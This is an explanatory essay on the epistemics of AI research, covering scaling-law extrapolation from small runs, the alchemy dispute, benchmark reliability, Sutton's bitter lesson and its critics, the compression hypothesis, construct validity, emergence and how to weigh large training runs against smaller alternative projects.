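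For the new test, they fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. They tried about 510 combinations of settings for post-norm at each of the two smaller sizes, and 128 in every other case. The whole experiment used about as much compute as four or five training runs with 1 billion parameters. Pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster with scale over the sizes they tested. This result is more convincing because post-norm did worse even though they tried more settings for it.

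The experiment was less informative about much larger models. When Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually reach a lower loss than pre-norm, but when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. The small runs couldn't show which assumption was right because estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely from one sample of runs to another. The researchers preferred pre-norm because it did better near the sizes they had measured and was easier to tune, and they advise against choosing a design just because its curve ends lowest.

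They also knew the accepted answer before they started, so the test shows that small experiments can recover a known result, which is easier than settling an open question. The question may still be open for some kinds of network, since Keel, the design for very deep networks in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, is a new version of post-norm.

Researchers also have to keep the training data the same, because otherwise they can't assume that a design that lowers the loss will improve capabilities. Small experiments are therefore a better guide to changes in design than to changes in data, although data may affect capabilities just as much.

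One of the most important decisions in the history of large models rested on misleading small-scale evidence. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with larger budgets should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate, which implied that many early language models were trained on too little data for their size. GPT-3, for example, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that affect small models most, such as how to count parameters and how to tune models of different sizes.

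The mistake wasted compute, but GPT-3 still acquired in-context learning. A developer can be right that a much larger model will do more even if they are wrong about the best way to train it. The general expectation is therefore harder to overturn than the research behind any one choice of method, but it gives developers little help in deciding what to change in the next run.

### The dispute over alchemy

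The best-known argument about these methods began in December 2017 at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), where Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award for a paper that had been influential over the previous ten years. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Alchemists made real advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but they also believed they could turn other metals into gold. Rahimi thought machine learning likewise produced useful things from methods that nobody understood, which might be acceptable for sharing photographs but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. Rahimi called for more theorems and simple experiments to explain why methods work.

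LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that useful inventions have often come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before a full theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also warned against rejecting methods because theory does not yet explain them. He thought this attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade despite good evidence that they worked.

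LeCun's examples are a good answer to the claim that researchers must understand a method before they use it, but a weaker answer to Rahimi's request for better experiments. The builder of a steam engine could change one part and measure how much coal the engine then burned. But a developer who changes the data, design and post-training together for a single large run learns only whether the new model is better, not which change improved it. Researchers can make progress on that question with controlled experiments long before they have a complete theory.

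*Turning biases into hypotheses through method* (2021) takes a position between the two. It argues that machine learning seems arbitrary because researchers focus on predictive performance and seldom state hypotheses about their choices of data and design. For the new layer, the team could go beyond reporting a lower loss and hypothesize that the layer helps because information passes more easily through deep networks. The advantage should then grow with depth and mostly vanish in shallow networks. If it does, the team has a reason to expect the same benefit in a deeper model.

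In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) doubt that resemblance to the brain can justify the methods of neural-network research, because that research has long been guided by what works. For example, researchers adopted backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to change each parameter, because it made training far more efficient, even though it is inconsistent with how brains learn. Similarly, biological neurons apply a nonlinear function to each input before adding the inputs together. Programmers could often copy this by changing one line of code, but few have. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that human intelligence is not yet good evidence that artificial networks can become generally intelligent.

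They also question how practical it is to follow whatever currently works best, because early success can attract so much effort that the alternatives never get a fair trial. Thousands of researchers have spent years improving transformers, so a new design may lose to them because fewer people have worked on tuning it. The success of transformers is strong evidence that they can do a great deal, but much weaker evidence that no other design could have done as well.

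### Exploratory research presented as confirmation

Herrmann and colleagues argue that most experimental work in machine learning is exploratory but is wrongly presented as confirmatory. Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, while confirmatory research tests an existing hypothesis with a design fixed in advance.

The example with ten useless ideas shows why the difference matters. Researchers can reasonably try many ideas, see which looks best, and report it as a promising lead. But they would be wrong to treat the same runs as proof that the idea works. Confirming it requires new runs, a fixed method of analysis, and preferably researchers who have no stake in the result.

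Some of the evidence for their argument comes from comparisons of statistical methods. Researchers comparing methods for predicting survival times found that they could give almost any method almost any rank by varying the datasets, the metric and the way of averaging results. Even a simple baseline could come out near the top. Forecasters face the same danger when they choose a curve after seeing the score.

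Herrmann and colleagues don't think more significance tests would solve this. Such tests usually assume a random sample from a defined population, but nobody has defined the population of all datasets or tasks a method might apply to. It is therefore hard to generalize from a significant advantage on 20 benchmarks to the next one. Careful analysis also doesn't remove the bias from a biased experiment. They recommend more replications and neutral comparisons, in which researchers equally familiar with all the methods fix the tasks and the analysis in advance.

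They also want more respect for exploration that openly aims at understanding. One of their examples is the first report of grokking, which didn't produce a better system for any application but gave later researchers a phenomenon to explain. They say that reviewers often ask for a performance improvement or a theoretical justification, which discourages people from writing such papers.

Their case is strongest for claims that one method is better than another. Many of their examples come from medical prediction, reinforcement learning and older language models, so these provide little evidence of how often the same problems affect today's largest systems. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much published work would fail to replicate. A large company may check its methods more carefully than is apparent from a published paper, because a bad decision can waste an expensive training run.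 Outsiders can't tell whether this happens, since companies publish few of their internal comparisons.

Wei and colleagues were exploring when they compiled their list of sudden gains, which suggested hypotheses about which abilities depend on scale. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score was closer to confirmation. It was a more severe test than the list, even though it covered only one result and the list covered many.

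### Benchmarks and working systems as a check

The main defence of current practice is that researchers still test their results empirically. When competitors share a benchmark, they can try to reproduce each other's results and have a strong incentive to expose false ones. Without shared tests, each team could choose questions that suited its own method. Herrmann and colleagues grant that public leaderboards provide fixed points for criticism and debate, even though some encourage a race for the top score.

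But a benchmark is a weaker check when researchers use it repeatedly. The blog post *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics* quotes the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, who compares getting a method to work on a dataset to a statistical test with very little power. Researchers adjust settings by hand, run several experiments and report the best, so success is weak evidence that the method works. One reader of the post suggests setting aside test data that nobody uses until all the choices are made. This protects against tuning to the test, but it can't show whether the test measures anything users need. In the 2022 survey, 88% of NLP researchers thought their field focused too much on improving benchmark scores.

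The same post lists other ways to judge a method, including mathematical theory, simulations, simple test problems, predictions on new data, acceptance by experts in a field of application, and commercial success. Each can fail, and even paying customers can be fooled. The post argues for using several because they have different weaknesses. For example, a lucky seed might explain one good benchmark score, but it would be unlikely to explain why a method also does well on new data and in practical use.

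Working systems now provide checks that are much harder to pass by accident. If the proof checker Lean accepts a model's proof, the result doesn't depend on a weak baseline or a conveniently chosen average. A program that does what a customer needs is similarly hard to explain as an artefact of scoring. AAAI's report argues that careful evaluation has become more important as the field relies more on emergent behaviour and less on properties that someone designed and validated. A developer who can't derive a model's abilities from its design has to test for them.

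Such a test applies to the whole system. If a recipe contains 30 changes and the model proves a new theorem, the recipe works, but ten of the changes may have contributed nothing and a few may have done harm. LeCun's defence strongly supports the claim that the recipe produces capable models, but Herrmann and colleagues' criticism still applies to most explanations of why it does. A developer who plans to repeat the recipe at a slightly larger scale can rely mainly on its past results. A developer who plans to replace half of it needs to know which parts were responsible, and a controlled comparison shows this much better than the success of the last model does.

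## Philosophical arguments for and against relying on scale

Evidence from past training runs can't by itself establish how far to trust a method in untried cases. Judging this also requires an argument, and researchers who defend or criticise relying on scale often state theirs only in part.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The argument runs roughly as follows:

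1. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge of the subject into their programs.
2. This helped in the short term, but progress then levelled off.
3. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, two general methods that can use ever more computation.
4. Computation keeps getting cheaper.
5. General methods that use more computation will therefore win in future too.

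The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

The falling cost of computation gives a reason for the pattern, which makes the argument stronger than a list of examples. But it explains only part of the recent growth in scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) plots data showing that the training compute of language models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, or about 6.8-fold a year. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys only about 1.4 times as much computation each year as it did the year before. Most of the rest has to come from budgets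 growing nearly fivefold a year, which can't continue for long.

Sutton also chose the four fields with hindsight. Even if they were a random sample, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions a study that found strong support for the lesson in 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference. The study strengthens Sutton's evidence from computer vision but doesn't add a new field.

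AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, fits the pattern less well. Andrews (2025) explains in *The Immortal Science of ML* that, along with the protein's own sequence, the system receives an alignment of related sequences, which carries information about evolution, and the known structures of similar proteins. AlphaFold 2 learns from a large amount of data, but biologists' knowledge determined which data it learns from.

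Andrews argues that nobody can generalise from data without background assumptions. The "no free lunch" theorems are a mathematical version of this point. Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next one. If every possible sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, every prediction rule is right half the time. A program can do better only if the world has some order and the program's assumptions match that order. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks still have a few assumptions built in, such as that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The history therefore supports building in less human knowledge rather than none.

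In all four of Sutton's fields, researchers had also chosen the task beforehand. Their experience is a reason to expect general methods to overtake specialised ones at a chosen task, but a much weaker reason to expect abilities to emerge that nobody was working on.

### Whether language models are an example of the lesson

Sutton doubts that large language models are a good example of his essay's argument, though many people cite it in support of them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed believe that the world is far more complex than any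 system or simulator, and that a system therefore has to keep updating what it has learned.

Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for a system that learns from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and scaled up from there, but in practice became locked into the knowledge-based approach. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitating people and learning from rewards complement each other. According to a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, he drew a comparison with fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

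The same history can therefore support opposite forecasts. Language models are the general method that wins if text is simply data, but they resemble the chess programs that lost if text is human knowledge. The four cases can't show which comparison is right, because none involved a system that learned from most of what people have written. Recent results with reinforcement learning favour Patel so far, since a model has to solve a problem occasionally before rewards can improve it, and pretraining on text makes those first successes possible.

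### Whether new domains resemble old ones

The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asks which problems the bitter lesson applies to. Chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can play any number of games against itself. For speech and vision, researchers could collect huge numbers of recordings and photographs.

In a speech in Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun accepted that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) reports his example that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. His company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action.

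Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sees a weakness that extends beyond the physical world. In another interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours but may have a worse career than one who did well after 100 hours. Sutskever expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything. He also pointed out that pretraining data is finite.

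Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep improving models in the near future. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that general intelligence still requires one or two big ideas. LeCun's alternative, world models, also depends on scale. World models need far more data than they now have, and some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry to supply it. LeCun therefore disagrees with the leading companies partly about what kind of data and model to scale.

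Sutskever gave the interview before the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall much faster in 2026. If larger training runs caused the acceleration, it counts against his view that increasing scale now helps much less than it did, but if a new network design caused it, it supports his view that progress now depends on ideas. Either way, Sutskever, LeCun and most respondents to the AAAI survey mainly doubt that scale is sufficient for human-level intelligence.

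### Expecting trends to break

Sutton expects an old pattern to continue, but in 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used past cases to argue that researchers should expect trends to break. In his view, increases in quantity have repeatedly changed what was possible in machine learning, so larger systems will probably behave in ways that nobody could predict by extrapolating from earlier results.

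Steinhardt gave four main cases. First, cheaper storage made it practical to learn from data at all. For example, the idea of statistical translation dates from 1949, but IBM did not publish its first such system until 1988. Second, faster computers later made deep neural networks practical. Third, GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Fourth, small networks showed grokking, in which they generalised only after long training.

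These cases support different claims. Storage and faster computers changed which methods researchers could use. Grokking came from training a small network for longer. Learning from the prompt is the only one of these cases in which an unplanned ability appeared in larger models, and a single case can't show how often to expect another.

Steinhardt also noted that the changes were coming closer together, around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, though he acknowledged that the list probably reflected selection and recency bias. The argument is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of what a larger model will do, but it can't show that the surprises will be useful.

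### From prediction to understanding

Another argument for scale, the compression hypothesis, relies on what prediction requires instead of on past successes. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote Sutskever's version, in which predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Written out, the argument is:

1. A model that predicts new text well has found regularities that allow a shorter description of the text.
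2. The shortest description includes a model of whatever produced the text.
3. As training lowers the loss, the network comes closer to that description.
4. A network that contains such a model can use it for other tasks.
5. A network with a low enough loss will therefore have many capabilities.

Better prediction provably allows shorter descriptions. With a suitable code, a model whose loss is L nats per token can be used to compress text to about L/ln 2 bits per token. If the loss falls from 2.70 to 2.10, a million tokens take about 3.0 million bits instead of 3.9 million, not counting the bits needed to store the model.

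The claim about the shortest description is plausible in some cases. The shortest program that produces a long table of planetary positions might well contain the law of gravity. The length of that program is called the table's Kolmogorov complexity. But no general procedure can find the shortest program, and neural network training does not search through all possible programs. A network may learn shortcuts instead, as happened when Vafa and colleagues trained one on orbits.

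Learning theory doesn't close this gap. One of its simplest guarantees concerns a developer who chooses from a finite set of models, |H| in number, using n independent examples. With 95% probability, the error rate of every model in the set on new examples differs from its error rate on those n examples by at most

√((ln|H| + ln 40) / 2n)

A network with 1 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings. Based on that count alone, guaranteeing that the network's error rates on training data and new data differ by no more than five percentage points would take about 2.2 trillion independent training examples. Networks often do well with far fewer, so this guarantee can't explain why they succeed.

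More refined guarantees use the VC dimension instead of the number of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. A class that is simple in the usual sense can still have a high VC dimension. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the example of curves of the form sin(ωx), which have one adjustable number, ω, but an infinite VC dimension. They add that researchers have done little to measure how a network's complexity changes during training.

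Both kinds of guarantee concern only how often a model will be wrong on new examples from the same source. A model that relies on shortcuts can have the same error rate as one that faithfully simulates the world. Learning theory can therefore support expecting a model to predict similar text well, but not the claim that it has an internal model of what produced the text.

Sutton rejects that further claim. He told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because people often write about what happened. A model needs some information about acids to complete a laboratory report that breaks off at "when we added the acid, the litmus paper turned". But text covers only what people noticed and wrote down, which is one reason it may be a poor guide to household chores.

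Researchers have to test experimentally whether a particular network has learned such a model, and the results are mixed. Othello-GPT represented the board, but Transformer mentions a network that gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York even though its internal map contained impossible routes.

### Whether anyone could refute the scaling hypothesis

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make a more basic objection, that the strong scaling hypothesis isn't falsifiable in its present form. They argue that the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, because loss might stop falling as a power law, but uninteresting by itself, because people care about lower loss only if it brings new abilities. The strong hypothesis is, in their view, the important one, but it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model can do nothing new, supporters of the hypothesis can answer that the ability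 will come later, or that nobody has tested for the right one.

The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than this suggests. A scaling law with an irreducible loss predicts that the curve will eventually flatten, so if loss stopped falling at 1.9, a supporter could set the irreducible loss to 1.9 and keep the law. For a fair test, researchers must fix the constants before the large run, as Marin did for its Delphi models.

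Researchers can also test specific versions of the strong hypothesis, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's coding score. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define emergent abilities as unpredictable, so a correctly forecast ability doesn't count as emergent. No forecast could then confirm the hypothesis, which is a good reason to drop unpredictability from the definition.

Supporters could make a testable forecast without saying which abilities will appear, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Suppose researchers list 100 tasks that the current model fails, and claim that a model with ten times the compute has a 20% chance of succeeding at each. They should expect about 20 successes. If the tasks are independent, the chance of ten or fewer is only about 0.6%, so that result would count heavily against the claim. Real tasks often share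 skills, which would make the number of successes vary more, so the researchers would need a varied list. Few supporters make forecasts of this kind, and the complaint is fair against the hypothesis as people usually state it.

### Whether a test measures the same ability in a machine

A forecast can specify a test and still be unclear about which ability is expected to emerge. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is said to measure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that tests designed for people have construct validity when given to language models.

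Their main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or want. They expect different tests of it to give consistent results in humans and other great apes, because the ability helped their ancestors cooperate and compete. Nobody has a similar account of what a language model's abilities are for, so there is less reason to think that such tests all measure the same thing in a model. For the same reason, they dismiss reports that gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 an IQ.

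This matters most when someone draws conclusions that go beyond the test. If a model writes a program that does what a customer needs, the customer can use it without knowing whether the model understands programming as a person does. But a high score on a law exam is weak evidence that a model can run a law office, because the exam leaves out much of the work, including parts that examiners can assume a human candidate is able to do.

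Kearns shows that agreement between tests can also be misleading. Suppose two unrelated abilities both improve with model size, and size accounts for four fifths of the variation in each score. The two scores will have a correlation of 0.8 across models of all sizes, but zero among models of the same size. The same thing happens with children's shoe sizes and vocabularies, which both increase with age.

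Psychologists often use a statistical method called factor analysis to find the abilities behind a set of scores. When Kearns applied it to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the dominant factor appeared to be mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its abilities and its abilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and fitted the results better. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws alone.

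Researchers can therefore test construct validity to some extent, but a factor that predicts scores on other benchmarks may not predict performance on work outside benchmarks. Kearns also cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly changed a model's score. Scores on a pure test of arithmetic would not depend so much on names.

### Whether "emergence" explains anything

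In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to using "emergent" as an explanation. He argues that a good explanation rules something out, whereas "emergent" applies to everything larger than a quark. People who learn that intelligence is emergent feel they have an explanation, but they can't make any new predictions about it.

Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" if a specific model follows it. "Translation emerged from scale" doesn't provide one. "Translation emerged because it helped the network predict bilingual pages" does, and it implies that removing those pages from the training data would weaken the ability. Gu and colleagues' account of how networks learn facts also qualifies, since it led to the correct prediction that removing some biographies would help.

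*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* points out that the word "emergence" does convey that a whole has a property its parts lack. In machine learning, calling an ability unplanned is also informative, because it rules out specific training for that ability and gives developers a reason to test for other abilities that nobody requested. But calling an ability emergent or unplanned doesn't explain why it appeared.

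Relying on scale can still be reasonable despite Yudkowsky's criticism, since useful methods often come before their explanations, as LeCun argued in the dispute over alchemy. But changing a method that no one can explain is risky. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to prevent scurvy in the 1790s, more than a century before chemists identified vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to lime juice, which contained much less of the vitamin, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875. Without an explanation, the navy couldn't tell that the change mattered. Developers who change their data or network design along with scale run a similar risk.

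### When an unlikely success is worth pursuing

A researcher can also defend a large training run without claiming that it will probably work. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, explain that scientists need less evidence to pursue an idea than to accept it. They measure how worthwhile it is to pursue an idea as

expected value of what scientists may learn − expected practical cost

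The expected value is an average over the outcomes in which scientists accept the idea, reject it or remain undecided. Applied to scale, the argument is that a training run that will probably fail can still be justified, because a new capability could bring a large enough benefit.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues have a narrower subject, mainly scientific ideas that deep learning models suggest. They leave aside ethical questions and large research programmes, both of which the bet on scale involves. But their method of weighing costs and benefits is general, and a simplified example shows how it could apply. Suppose a laboratory can spend $100 million on one large run. The table lists a money value for each outcome, including what the laboratory learns if the run fails.

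| Outcome of the large run | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new capability appears | 10% | $1,500 million | $150 million |
| The run shows that the approach has reached a limit | 30% | $40 million | $12 million |
| The result is unclear | 60% | $0 | $0 |

The expected value is $162 million, or $62 million after costs, so the run is a good bet by itself.

The laboratory could instead fund five smaller projects on different ideas, at $20 million each. Suppose each has a 5% chance of producing a method worth $1 billion and teaches the laboratory something worth $2 million on average. After costs, each project has an expected value of $32 million, so the five together are worth $160 million, which is $98 million more than the large run. If each project had only a 2% chance of success, the five would be worth $10 million and the large run would be the better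 choice. The two options are equal at about 3%, and nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance for an idea that has hardly been tried.

Neglecting alternatives does more harm when every company makes the same choice. Suppose 20 laboratories each pay for a large run with nearly the same method. If the method works for all of them or for none, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 10%. If ten of the laboratories together funded 50 independent projects instead, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of those projects succeeds would be 78%. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas. Each company may still have a good reason to scale if it fears falling behind the others.

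Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which an idea seems more worth pursuing than it is. For example, researchers may keep tuning models to set benchmark records without checking whether the benchmark measures an ability they care about. They may also overrate an idea because it is convenient to pursue. Sutskever describes scaling as a low-risk investment for companies, because they know that more compute and data will bring some improvement. Companies have no such assurance about an untested idea, so it is harder to defend in a budget even if its expected value is higher. Small pilot studies could correct some of this bias. In the example, spending a few million dollars to find out whether the alternatives were closer to 2% or 5% could change how the laboratory should spend the other $100 million.
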